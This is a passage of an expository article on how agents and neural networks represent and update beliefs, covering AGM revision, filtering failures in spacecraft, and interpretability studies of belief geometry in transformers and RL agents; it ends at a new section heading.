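Some agents, including many built on language models, store beliefs as sentences without probabilities. These agents can't record that a belief has become slightly less likely, so they have to either keep it or drop it.

The standard theory of such decisions is the AGM model, which Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson published in 1985. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006, revised 2026) explains, the model represents an agent's beliefs by a set *K* of sentences that includes everything that follows logically from them. No real agent has drawn every such conclusion, so the philosopher Isaac Levi interprets the set as what the agent is committed to believing. The agent can add a sentence (expansion), remove one (contraction), or add one while removing whatever contradicts it (revision). Revision by a sentence *p* combines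 the other two operations:

*K* ∗ *p* = (*K* ÷ not-*p*) + *p*

Suppose the office robot believes that Ana is in her office and that her light is on whenever she is there, so it also believes that the light is on. Then it sees that the light is off. Before it can add this observation, it has to give up either its belief about where Ana is or the rule about her light, and logic alone does not determine which. The AGM model requires the agent to give up no more than it must, and a later addition by Gärdenfors ranks beliefs by how useful they are for inquiry or decisions. General rules usually rank above single facts because they explain more, so the robot should keep the rule and conclude that Ana has gone out.

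Two agents with the same beliefs may revise them differently. In an example from the encyclopedia, Abe and Bob both believe the Liberal Party will support a subsidy and Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs independently, while Bob bases his belief about Smith on his view that she will vote for the subsidy if and only if her party supports it. When both learn the party opposes the subsidy, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, but Bob now expects her not to. They differed in which beliefs they based on which others, and a complete list of what each believed beforehand would not have shown this.

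In *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992), Katsuno and Mendelzon argue that the AGM rules suit an agent learning about a world that stays the same. They call this "revision" and use "update" for when the world has changed. In *A Kripke-Lewis semantics for belief update and belief revision* (2024), Bonanno gives an example in which the same sentence leads to different conclusions under revision and update.

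An agent stands outside two rooms, A and B, and believes that the lights are either both on or both off. In one scenario, nobody has entered either room, and a camera shows that the light in B is on, so the agent should conclude that the light in A is on too. In the other scenario, the agent sees a robot enter B, where a motion sensor turns the light on if it was off. The agent again learns that the light in B is on, but learns nothing about A.

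Filtering makes this distinction with its two steps. Suppose "both on" and "both off" each have a probability of 0.5. The photograph is an observation, so the correction step eliminates "both off". The robot's entry is an event that changes the world, so the prediction step moves the 0.5 from "both off" to "only B on". Katsuno and Mendelzon's rules do much the same without probabilities. The agent replaces each situation it considers possible with the nearest situation in which the new sentence is true.

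The rules leave open what "nearest" means. Aravanis (2021), in *Relevance in Belief Update*, proves that some methods obey all of them and still give the wrong answer. For example, a method could treat "both on" as the situation nearest to "both off", so that when the light in B is switched on, the agent would wrongly believe that the one in A is on too. Aravanis prevents this by adding a rule that an update must not affect facts unrelated to the new sentence. *A knowledge-based framework for belief change, part II* (1994) argues that Katsuno and Mendelzon's kind of update depends on strong assumptions that may limit its use in AI.

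Bonanno argues that revision and update are closer than most researchers think. In his account, both scenarios follow the same procedure, except that the situation nearest to "both off" is "both on" for the photograph and "only B on" for the robot. This makes the theory simpler, but an agent still has to know whether the world has changed in order to choose the right kind of nearness. It can't learn this from a note that records only "the light in B is on".

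### When the model is wrong

Bayes' rule multiplies probabilities, so if the predicted probability of a state is zero, no observation can raise it. Only the predict step can raise it, and only if the model allows a transition into that state. In the row of four squares, the goal has a probability of zero after the robot fails to see it, but the next move east raises this to 0.45, before the robot looks again. In the original tiger problem, the tiger can't change doors while the agent listens, so an agent that starts out certain the tiger is on the left will still be certain after a hundred growls from the right. If the model gives an observation zero probability in every state the agent considers possible, the rule requires division by zero, and the updated belief is undefined.

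The AGM model does cover such cases. The logician Adam Grove pictured the situations an agent considers possible as the centre of a set of nested spheres, with less plausible situations further out. If new information rules out everything in the centre, the agent moves to the nearest sphere that contains situations compatible with that information. But the AGM model requires the agent to accept all new information, which the encyclopedia calls the most controversial of the basic rules for revision. An agent with a faulty sensor would have to believe every reading. Later versions let the agent reject some information, for instance when it contradicts a protected core of beliefs.

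Engineers build similar protections into spacecraft, and these can fail too. In April 2023 a lander belonging to the Japanese company ispace was descending towards the Moon when it passed over a cliff about 3 kilometres high at the rim of a crater, and its measured altitude rose sharply. According to ispace (2023), the software was designed to reject readings far from its own estimate in case the sensor failed, so it classified the correct readings as faulty and stopped using the sensor. When the estimated altitude reached zero, the lander was still about 5 kilometres up. It kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel, then fell. The company had changed the landing site after a major design review, and its simulations had not adequately covered the terrain on the new route.

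The European lander Schiaparelli crashed on Mars in October 2016 after its software used false sensor readings. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* traces the crash to a few moments when the lander was rotating faster than its sensor could measure. The software used the sensor's readings to estimate which way the lander was pointing, then combined this estimate with radar readings and calculated that the lander was below ground. It released the parachute early and fired the thrusters for 3 seconds instead of 30, and the lander fell from about 3.7 kilometres. BBC News' *Schiaparelli* adds that investigators thought the craft could still have landed safely if the software had contained other checks.

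A wrong sensor model can also corrupt a belief state gradually, even when no single reading looks strange. Suppose someone has swapped the left and right microphones of the agent in the tiger problem. The agent hears the tiger on the wrong side 85% of the time but still treats each growl as 85% reliable. It becomes confident as quickly as before, but usually about the wrong door. Each time it becomes 97% sure where the tiger is and opens the other door, it has a 97% chance of meeting the tiger.

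The agent can detect some faults by checking how well it predicts its own observations. With working microphones, it would hear two successive growls from different sides 25.5% of the time. With microphones that pick up only noise, this would happen half the time, so a long run of sounds would reveal the problem. An agent that doesn't check will still reach 97% confidence after an average of four meaningless sounds. No amount of listening would reveal swapped microphones, because the agent would still hear successive growls from different sides 25.5% of the time.

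An agent can learn that the wiring is swapped by opening doors, provided that its model includes that possibility. Suppose it treats the wiring as part of the hidden state and gives a swap a 1% probability. If it opens a door that it is 97% confident is safe and finds the tiger, the probability of a swap rises to about 25%. If the same thing happens again, it rises to 91%.

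## Do neural networks form belief states without being told to?

People usually train a neural network only to produce certain outputs, such as accurate next-token predictions or actions that earn a high reward. The network may form a belief distribution anyway, because one would help with the task. To test this, researchers generate training data from processes simple enough that they can calculate the correct belief at every step, then look for that belief in the network's activations.

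### Predicting a process with hidden states

The usual source of such data is a hidden Markov model (HMM), which moves at random among hidden states and emits a token at each move. It is like a POMDP without actions or rewards. Each token *x* has a matrix *T*⁽ˣ⁾, in which the entry in row *i* and column *j* is the probability that a process in state *i* emits *x* and moves to state *j*. Someone who knows these matrices but sees only the tokens can update a belief distribution, written as a row of probabilities, like this:

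new belief = (old belief × *T*⁽ˣ⁾) / (sum of the entries of old belief × *T*⁽ˣ⁾)

This is filtering, with the predict and correct steps combined in one matrix.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the rule with the Zero-One-Random process, which emits a 0, a 1 and a random bit in an endless cycle. Its hidden states, S0, S1 and SR, mark its place in the cycle. A predictor that starts observing at an unknown point begins with a belief of (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) over these states.

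Suppose the first token is a 1. S0 never emits a 1. S1 always does and then moves to SR, so its probability of 1/3 goes to SR. SR emits a 1 half the time and then moves to S0, so half of its 1/3, or 1/6, goes to S0. These amounts add up to 1/2, and dividing each by this total gives a new belief of (1/3, 0, 2/3) over (S0, S1, SR). If the next token is a 0, it came either from S0, whose 1/3 goes to S1, or from SR, where half of the 2/3 goes to S0. Dividing each amount by their sum gives a belief of (1/2, 1/2, 0).

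The next token is now equally likely to be 0 or 1, as it was at the start, but the predictor knows more than it did then. The difference appears one token later:

| Tokens seen | Belief in S0, S1, SR | Chance that the next token is 1 | Chance that the next two are 00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

A recurrent network that stored only "50/50" in all three cases would do badly on the token after next. If a 0 came next, the token after it would certainly be 1 in the second case and 0 in the third, but the network would have no record of which case it was in. In Filan's interview *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics*, Riechers cites a 2001 result by Shalizi and Crutchfield which implies that predicting every next token as well as possible requires predicting the entire future as well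 as possible. Training on the next token alone should therefore favour networks that keep the whole belief.

The result applies to recurrent networks. Transformers don't have to compress their past inputs, and Shai and colleagues acknowledge that the implication for transformers is "much less obvious", so they trained some to test whether they form belief states.

### A fractal in the residual stream

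A belief over three states corresponds to a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. The belief geometry of a process is the arrangement of all the points that an ideal predictor can reach. Ray, Riechers and Shai (2026) point out in *The Geometry of Nonergodic Composition* that the Zero-One-Random process has only seven such points.

Shai and colleagues' main test used a process called Mess3, with three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. With their settings, it amounts to the moving-tiger problem with a third door. The hidden state stays the same 90% of the time, and the token identifies it correctly 85% of the time. The order of the tokens matters, so almost every new sequence leads to a new belief. For example, A followed by B gives (0.36, 0.59, 0.05), while B followed by A gives (0.59, 0.36, 0.05). Each token maps the whole triangle of possible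 beliefs onto a smaller, distorted copy of itself, and a long sequence produces copies within copies. The result is a fractal, which a network is unlikely to match by accident.

The transformer had four layers and a 64-dimensional residual stream, and it was trained only to predict the next token. Shai and colleagues ran every possible input sequence through it and recorded the residual stream after the last layer. They then used linear regression to map those 64 numbers as closely as possible to the three probabilities an ideal predictor would compute. When plotted, the mapped activations formed the fractal.

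A regression on 64 numbers can partly fit whatever shape the researcher is looking for. Shai and colleagues therefore refitted it on only 20% of the data, and it worked about as well on the other 80%. They also shuffled the beliefs, so that the target was the same fractal but each sequence was paired with the wrong point. The regression then mapped every sequence to the centre of the triangle. The geometry also emerged gradually during training, so it was not just a product of the network's design.

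Mess3 can't be used to test whether the network represents more than the next-token probabilities, because in this process those probabilities are enough to work out the belief. A second process, Random-Random-XOR (RRXOR), allows that test. It emits two random bits, then a 1 if they differ or a 0 if they match, and starts again. An ideal predictor can reach 36 beliefs, many of which give the same next-token prediction. For example, a predictor that knows its position in the cycle has different beliefs before the first and second random bits, but gives 0 and 1 equal probability both times.

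For each pair of beliefs, Shai and colleagues compared the distance between the network's representations with the distance between the true beliefs and with the distance between the next-token predictions. Distances between the true beliefs explained 95% of the variation in distances between the representations (R² = 0.95), while distances between the next-token predictions explained only 31%. The network represented distinctions between beliefs that did not affect its next-token prediction.

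These distinctions were spread across the network's layers, so the regression could not recover the belief geometry from any one layer and worked only on the activations of all the layers joined together. The last layer only has to produce a next-token prediction, so beliefs that give the same prediction can merge there.

The task does not require the representation to be linear. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer whose weights Rick Goldstein chose by hand, which predicts RRXOR perfectly but does not represent the belief geometry linearly. Training, however, tends to produce networks whose beliefs a linear map can recover, which is convenient for anyone using linear probes.

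### How attention approximates the update

The regression shows that the network encodes the beliefs, but not how it computes them. The update rule is recursive, since each belief depends on the one before. But attention processes all positions in parallel, so a single layer has no previous belief to start from.

Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, studied how one-layer transformers trained on Mess3 get around this. They found that attention computes an approximation, which they call a constrained belief update:

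constrained belief = *π* + Σₙ (*b*ₙ − *π*)

Here *π* is the belief before any tokens arrive, and *b*ₙ is what someone would believe about the present state if they had seen only the token *n* places back. Each token contributes a correction, and attention adds these corrections up.

In one of their settings, the hidden state stays the same 70% of the time and the token matches it 60% of the time. After a single A, the exact rule and the approximation both give the matching state a probability of 0.60. After two As, the exact rule gives 0.73 and the approximation 0.75. After a long run of As, they give 0.82 and 0.93. The approximation overshoots because each correction is calculated independently of the others.

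The theory also predicts how much attention each token should get. Suppose the hidden state moves to each of the other two states with probability *x*, and the belief in some state exceeds 1/3 by *d*. Without new tokens, this excess shrinks to *d*(1 − 3*x*) after one step and *d*(1 − 3*x*)ⁿ after *n* steps. Piotrowski and colleagues call their account spectral because the factor 1 − 3*x* is an eigenvalue of the process's transition matrix. If attention computes the constrained update, its weight on a token should fall by this factor with each step back, whichever token it is. In the setting above, *x* is 0.15, so the factor is 0.55. The trained network's attention weights closely followed this pattern.

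When *x* is greater than 1/3, the factor is negative. Each of the other hidden states is then more likely to come next than the current one, so evidence for a state at one step becomes evidence against it at the next. Attention weights can't be negative, so a single attention head (one set of attention weights) can't represent this alternation. According to the theory, the network needs a second head, so that one can add corrections and the other can subtract them. Consistent with this, transformers with one head learned an incomplete geometry and predicted less well, while those with two heads learned the full geometry.

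After attention, the layer's feed-forward network, which processes each position separately, transforms the constrained geometry into a close approximation of the exact one. Piotrowski and colleagues describe this step in less detail.

Piotrowski and colleagues' evidence is in one respect stronger than a successful regression, because they found the geometry with principal component analysis, which picks out the directions in which activations vary most and doesn't use the correct beliefs, although they sometimes rotated the result slightly. The theory also correctly predicted how the network's intermediate step would differ from Bayes' rule. The match was best when tokens were right between 20% and 60% of the time. At the first two positions in a sequence, the vectors representing the tokens pointed the opposite way from the prediction, and the researchers don't know why.

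### Several hidden processes at once

The exact belief distribution for 30 lights would not fit in any residual stream. But if the lights are independent, one number per light is enough. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) asked in *Transformers learn factored representations* whether transformers learn this kind of compact representation on their own.

One experiment combined the outputs of five independent processes into a single token, so that each of 432 tokens stood for one combination of outputs. Nothing in the data indicated that the tokens had parts. Three of the processes were versions of Mess3. The other two were generalized HMMs, for which the predictor tracks numbers that need not be probabilities. A joint belief about all five processes varies in 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs vary in two dimensions each, or 10 in total.

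At the start of training, about 100 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations. By the end, 11 were enough, whereas a joint belief would have needed 135. Larger networks with 480 dimensions, more than enough for the joint belief, gave similar results. The five beliefs occupied nearly perpendicular parts of the residual stream, with a small overlap. This matters for anyone who wants to read or change one belief without disturbing the others.

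Storing beliefs separately can lose information. If the agent outside two rooms believes the lights are either both on or both off, it would store a probability of 0.5 for each light and lose the fact that they match. Shai and colleagues tested how networks handle this by randomly replacing some tokens with noise. The five processes were still independent, but the correct beliefs about them became dependent, because an unlikely output from one process suggests that the whole token is noise and therefore weaker evidence about the other four.

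The networks still began by compressing their activations to about 10 dimensions, within a few hundred training steps, even though this made their predictions worse. When 20% of the tokens were random, they stayed near 10 dimensions. With more noise, they gradually used more dimensions and recovered some of the lost information. Recurrent networks also tended to keep beliefs separate, though larger ones did so less clearly. So a network may have accurate beliefs about each of two things but have lost, or not yet learned, how they are connected.

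Training data can also come from several sources, only one of which is active at a time. A predictor then has to infer both which source is active and what state that source is in, much like the agent in the maze with the unknown painter. Ray and colleagues trained a transformer on sequences from two versions of Mess3. A coin toss at the start of each sequence determined which version produced it. Both versions used the same three tokens, so no single token was enough to identify the source.

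The correct belief assigns probabilities to six hidden states, three for each source. Each state's probability is its probability within its source multiplied by the probability that the source is active. The possible beliefs about each source's three states form a triangle, which grows as evidence for that source builds up, while the other source's triangle shrinks towards a point. Ray and colleagues found this geometry in the residual stream. A linear map recovered the beliefs with an R² of about 0.985 on contexts not used to fit it. The belief varies in five dimensions and the next-token prediction in only two, so the network again represented more information than it needed to predict the next token.

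The same procedure applied to an untrained network gave an R² of about 0.45. Random weights still mix recent tokens into the activations, and a regression can extract a fair amount of information about the belief from that mixture. An R² of 0.45 from a trained network would therefore not show that it had learned to track beliefs. Ray and colleagues note that the geometry emerges most cleanly when training starts from small weights, so the initial weights may affect how easy a network's beliefs are to find.

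### Networks trained by reward

Researchers had looked for beliefs in agents trained by reward, mostly recurrent networks, several years before the work on transformers.

An early example is *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018), which trained agents to play Capture the Flag, a game in which two teams try to steal each other's flags. The agents learned from only the pixels on the screen and the game's points, and each saw only its own view. The researchers used the game engine to answer 200 yes/no questions, such as "Do I have the flag?" and "Did I see my teammate recently?", then fitted a logistic regression, a type of linear probe, to predict each answer from the agent's internal state.

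The probe for whether both flags were lying away from their bases scored 91%, compared with 70% for an agent trained by a simpler method. The score is the chance that the probe ranks a random moment when the fact is true above a random moment when it is false, so guessing would score 50%. One neuron was active exactly when the agent's teammate was holding the flag. But a probe for a fact does not show whether the agent represents how likely the fact is, and the game is too complicated for anyone to calculate the correct belief distribution. The method also can't show whether the agent represents facts outside the 200.

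In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues trained neural networks on tasks where the best possible agent is known. Ten were prediction tasks, such as guessing the next toss of a coin with an unknown bias. Four were "bandits", in which the network repeatedly chooses between two options with unknown payoffs and is trained by reward. The biases or payoffs changed after every 20 steps, so the network had to work them out from its recent history. The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the best possible agents.

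To compare their memories, Mikulik and colleagues tried to translate each agent's internal states into the other's. Translating the network's states into the ideal agent's worked well, but the reverse was less accurate. For a coin, an ideal agent only needs to count heads and tails, so heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads leave it in the same state. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the network ends up in two different states because nothing in its training encourages it to discard the order. If so, the network's memory contains both the belief and details that the ideal agent discards.

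In the bandit tasks, untrained networks' states matched the ideal agent's about as well as trained networks' states did. A large recurrent network with random weights tends to end up in a different state after each history, so a flexible enough translator can recover anything that depends on the history. Mikulik and colleagues used a quite flexible translator, a neural network with three hidden layers.

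### Relevant and irrelevant beliefs

In theory, an agent can discard information that does not affect its rewards. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, tested whether trained networks do so. They trained recurrent networks to estimate the Q-function in several environments, including a T-maze with a corridor of 50 squares. During training, they measured how many bits of information the network's memory and the correct belief give about each other, a quantity called mutual information.

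In this maze the maximum is 6.7 bits, enough to identify the agent's position and the side the treasure is on. The best networks reached about 6.5 bits, and no network with fewer than 5 earned the highest reward. An agent can solve such a maze with one bit of memory, but these networks needed more because of how they were trained. With discounting, the value a Q-function gives each action depends on how far away the treasure is. Lambrechts and colleagues observe that estimating these values generally takes more information than acting well.

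The experiments also included quantities that drifted at random and had no effect on the reward. As training went on, the networks' memory held more information about the relevant beliefs and less about the irrelevant ones, though it did not lose the irrelevant information completely. With four irrelevant quantities, the memory still contained more bits about them than about the maze, partly because there was much more to know about them. The networks also held less information about the correct belief when the agent acted more randomly than usual, so a belief found in ordinary runs may be less accurate in unusual ones.

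Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, trained networks on two versions of a task that neuroscientists had used with mice. The animal smells an odour and gets a drink 1.2 to 2.8 seconds later, except that in one version 10% of the drinks never come. The networks took no actions and learned only to predict future reward. When some drinks were omitted, a linear map from a network's 50 units accounted for 67% of the variation in the correct beliefs after training, up from 41% before. When the drink always came, the figure rose from 38% to 61%.

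Networks with only two units could also predict the reward accurately, but their activity matched the beliefs much less well. The task therefore did not require a full belief distribution, even though larger networks formed one.

The clearest difference between trained and untrained networks was how their activity changed over time. After an odour, an ideal predictor should keep expecting a drink for up to 2.8 seconds and then conclude that none is coming. After a drink, it should return to its resting belief sooner, after 2 seconds. Every trained network with 50 units returned to rest more slowly after an odour than after a drink, and the untrained networks did not. Hennig and colleagues suggest that this kind of test may be more reliable than decoding, because a regression can find beliefs in a random network with enough units, but such a network is much less likely to update them correctly.

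More recent work has moved towards how agents represent other agents. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) gives an agent a partner whose speed at each task it can't observe and has to infer from behaviour. As the title indicates, the agent's memory comes to represent the partner's abilities only when they matter. An agent's memory can also represent what the agent itself will do next, which raises the separate question of whether it contains plans.

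Some designers don't rely on belief states emerging on their own. *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) proposes a recurrent network whose memory stores an estimate and its uncertainty separately, much like a Kalman filter. *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) starts from the output of a particle filter and compares ways of training a network to summarize it. It describes reward as "sparse and indirect" guidance for learning what to keep. Training the network to reconstruct every detail may preserve irrelevant ones, while training it to predict only what the task needs may discard uncertainty that would lead an agent to gather more information.

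### Small worlds with known answers

Researchers could make all these comparisons with an exact belief distribution only because they knew how the data was generated. The processes in Shai and colleagues' 2024 experiments had between three and five hidden states and two or three tokens, whereas language models have vocabularies of more than 50,000 tokens. Shai and colleagues point out that for a realistic board game, let alone natural language, the full belief distribution would have more dimensions than the residual stream. A network could represent it only in compressed form. The experiments with five processes show one way to compress, but those processes were designed so that they could be separated cleanly, and it is not known how far the hidden causes of ordinary text can be.

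It is also hard to decide which beliefs to look for. Infinitely many HMMs can generate the same data, and each has different hidden states to hold beliefs about. Shai and colleagues expect networks to represent beliefs about the hidden states of the smallest such HMM, which they could work out because they had written the process that generated their data. Nobody has a generator for ordinary text, so researchers studying large language models have to choose which beliefs to look for in some other way.

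## Do large language models track beliefs in ordinary text?

The words of a newspaper article depend on its topic, its writer's purpose, the grammar of the sentence so far and much else. Nobody has a complete list of these hidden variables or the rules by which they change, so nobody can calculate what a perfect predictor would believe after each word. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, adds that people can't reliably judge even familiar properties, such as how specific a reference is, from a single token. Researchers therefore have no agreed target for a probe of beliefs about ordinary text.

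### A hidden variable planted in text

One way around this is to add a hidden variable to otherwise ordinary text. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, did this by steering a language model, Gemma-2-2B, which means changing its activations as it runs. Jerpelea chose eight unrelated features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into thousands of features, each with its own direction in the residual stream. At every token, Jerpelea added one of the eight directions to the model's residual stream, strongly enough to affect the choice of words but weakly enough to leave the text readable.

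The eight directions form a ring, and the hidden variable is which one is active. At each token the variable stays where it is with probability 0.95 and otherwise moves to one of its two neighbours, so it stays put for about 20 tokens on average. Gemma generated 400,000 documents of 256 tokens each this way. Jerpelea then trained a "student", a transformer with 110 million parameters, to predict the next token in these documents from the text alone.

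For comparison, Jerpelea built an ideal observer that uses the rules of the ring and runs Gemma under each of the eight directions to compute how probable each makes the next token. It combines the rules with these probabilities by filtering. The result is exact only if past steering affects later tokens solely through the text. Transformers normally save intermediate results for earlier tokens, and these would have carried other traces of the steering, so Jerpelea recomputed them from the plain text at every step.

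Each token carries so little evidence that even the ideal observer identifies the active direction only 76.2% of the time. A linear probe of the student identified it 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The probe explained about half the variation in the ideal observer's beliefs (R² = 0.49). Probes of transformers trained on small artificial processes have done far better, but this student had to pick out a faint signal while learning to predict English.

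Most of that score doesn't depend on the ring. Jerpelea trained a second student on text steered in the same eight directions, except that the variable could jump to any of the other seven with equal probability. Tested on the same documents as the first student, it reached an R² of 0.41 and an accuracy of 52%. It had learned to recognize the effects of the eight directions, but its training text contained no ring. The 0.41 is therefore roughly what a network can achieve when it tracks beliefs using the right evidence but the wrong rule for how the variable moves.

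Jerpelea attributes the gap of 0.08 to the first student's knowledge of which directions are neighbours. That knowledge should help little before the variable first moves, and the two students' scores are indistinguishable on those early tokens. But the gap is small and comes from one ring, one teacher and one set of directions. It also doesn't show that the student uses the belief to predict, because Jerpelea did not intervene on the belief.

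The student's activations give better evidence that it learned the ring. Jerpelea averaged them for each direction and checked whether the eight averages lay on a ring. They did, in the right order, but activations just after a move may still hold traces of the previous direction. That direction is always a neighbour, so the traces could have pulled neighbouring averages together and created the appearance of a ring. Jerpelea therefore repeated the test using only tokens from before the first move. The ring was no longer visible in the two main axes of variation, but the averages still formed a rough circle in another plane, which accounted for 38% of the variation among them. Of the 2,520 possible orders of eight points on a ring, the true one fitted best. In the second student, and in a third trained on unsteered text, the true order ranked near the middle.

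So a transformer can pick up a hidden variable that someone has built into realistic text. The experiment can't show whether ordinary text contains variables as well defined as this one.

### A search for triangles

Levinson looked for such variables in Gemma-2-9B, a larger model trained on ordinary text. The possible beliefs about three states form a triangle, and those about four form a tetrahedron. The general term for these shapes is a simplex. Levinson took 16,384 features from a sparse autoencoder, grouped those with related directions, and fitted a simplex to the activations of each group. On a small transformer trained on five artificial processes at once, the method recovered all five, with an average R² of 0.61. In Gemma it produced 13 candidates.

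Activations can form a triangle without representing a belief. In one candidate triangle, the corners seemed to stand for instructions, promotional text and metadata. If a separate feature responds to each kind of text, the activations will spread over a triangle even if the model never represents anything like "probably an instruction, possibly an advertisement". Levinson calls this a tiling artifact and tests for it by checking whether position in the triangle predicts the next token better than the best single feature does. In this candidate, position predicted no better than that feature.

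Five of the 13 candidates passed the test on at least one of two sets of samples, one near the corners and one in the interior. None of the three comparison groups of randomly chosen features passed on either set. Levinson also steered the model towards particular corners and had another language model judge whether the text changed as expected. Only one candidate had support from both tests, but Levinson didn't run the second on the other four that had passed the first, because the judge couldn't reliably recognize what their corners stood for.

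The corners of the surviving candidate seem to correspond to third-, first- and second-person text. Its steering score was 0.419, not far above the best random group's 0.358. The judge could hardly recognize the second-person corner even in unsteered text. The position in the triangle predicted better than the best single feature near the corners, where one possibility dominates, but worse in the interior, where a belief would record uncertainty. Levinson describes the findings as preliminary, and it remains unclear whether this triangle is a belief.

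### Beliefs about numbers and stories

Researchers can also study an unmodified model by controlling its input. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B sequences of numbers such as "533, 460, 689", drawn at random from a bell curve. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the curve, so it had inferred the mean and spread from its context.

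When Sarfati and colleagues varied the mean from 300 to 700, the model's activations traced a smooth curve, and they traced another when the researchers varied the spread. Linear probes could tell nine means apart with up to 99% accuracy, but a probe fitted to separate two neighbouring means worked progressively worse further along the curve, because the curve bends.

Because the activations lie along a curve, a researcher who steers them in a straight line to change the mean the model expects may also change the spread. Suppose the model expects numbers around 300 with a spread of 100, and a researcher wants it to expect numbers around 500 with the same spread. The usual method is to find the average activations for 300 and for 700 and move halfway along the straight line between them. This brings the predicted mean to 500 but makes the spread much too large, because the midpoint of the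 line is off the curve and no longer resembles the activations for any sequence with a spread of 100. Moving the activations along the curve instead raised the mean and left the spread close to 100.

Sarfati and colleagues also switched the mean from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers. The model's predicted mean soon reached 700. Its predicted spread widened at first and took about 300 more numbers to return to normal. By then, an observer who assumed that all 1,300 numbers came from the same bell curve would have expected a mean of only

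(1,000 × 300 + 300 × 700) / 1,300 = 392

The model did not update as this observer would, but it did not necessarily break Bayes' rule, because whether an update is correct depends on the world model it assumes. An observer who allowed for changes in the mean would also discount old numbers, as the agent does when the tiger can move. When the mean switched back and forth several times, the model adapted faster at later switches, as if it had learned to expect them.

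The model needs only the mean and spread to predict the next number, so the experiment can't show whether it keeps information beyond what that prediction requires, as some transformers trained on artificial processes do.

Ordinary stories have no bell curve to compare with, so Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *Stories in Space*, used the model's own judgements instead. After each sentence of a story, they asked Llama-3.1-8B to rate the story's happiness, sadness, anger and other emotions from 0 to 10. A linear probe predicted these ratings from activations recorded while the model read the story without any question, with a typical error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Steering towards sadness raised the ratings for anger as well as sadness and lowered those for happiness, so the activations evidently carry information that the answers depend on. But the experiment can't show whether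 the ratings are right, or whether a 5 for sadness means that the model is unsure or that the story is moderately sad.

### What a character believes

A reader has to distinguish what is true in a story from what each character knows. Suppose Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither can see what the other does. Carla believes that the cup contains coffee, but Bob doesn't know what is in it. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) worked out how Llama-3-70B answers questions about such stories.

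As the model reads, it gives each character, container and drink a label for its order of appearance. At the word "coffee", it stores the labels of the character and container that go with it, here "second character" and "second container". When a question mentions Carla and the cup, attention uses their labels to find the matching drink and retrieves its label, "second drink". The model then uses that label to retrieve the word "coffee". Prakash and colleagues call each of these retrievals a lookback.

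The researchers tested the account by copying activations at the last token of the prompt from the model's run on a second story into its run on the first story. In the second story, Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea. Copying at layers after 56 changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea", so those layers hold the word itself. Copying between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer", which is wrong for both stories but is what the account predicts. Those layers hold only the label "first drink", and the first drink in the first story is beer.

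If the story adds that Bob can see what Carla does, the model uses another lookback to bring in information about Carla when the question is about Bob. The main experiments used 80 template-based examples that the model had answered correctly, so they explain how it succeeds but not why it fails on other stories.

This way of keeping a belief state differs from filtering. The model stores an indexed record of the story and works out a character's beliefs when a question requires them. Someone who examined the activations before the question might find only the information needed to derive the answer.

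### Good predictions from a bad map

The evidence so far suggests that language models track a good deal of information. But researchers have also found that networks can predict very well with a badly flawed representation of the world.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The transformers almost always proposed legal turns and usually found the shortest route. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by these directions, it contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. The transformers' route planning broke down when they had to take detours.

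A high rate of legal moves is weak evidence that a model tracks the state of a game. In one simple game, players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until all are full. A program that picks columns at random, without using any information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full. Nearly perfect next-token prediction therefore doesn't guarantee a nearly correct model of the game, although perfect prediction would guarantee a correct one.

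Vafa and colleagues therefore compared longer continuations. A model should allow the same onward journeys after any two routes to the same junction, and at least some different ones after routes to different junctions. The transformers trained on taxi routes often failed these tests. The tests count a continuation as impossible if the model gives it a probability below a chosen threshold. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) uses adversarial sequences to avoid choosing a threshold.

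A later experiment tested more directly whether a network had learned general laws. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted positions with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which should be easy for a network that has learned Newton's laws. The formulas they found to match its answers were nonsensical, and each of five samples of solar systems gave a different one.

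These were specialized networks, much smaller than today's large language models. But general-purpose models have related problems. In *Theory of Space* (2026), they explore a space they can observe only in part and report a map as they go. They sometimes overwrite or lose information they had recorded correctly.

### Do language models obey Bayes' rule?

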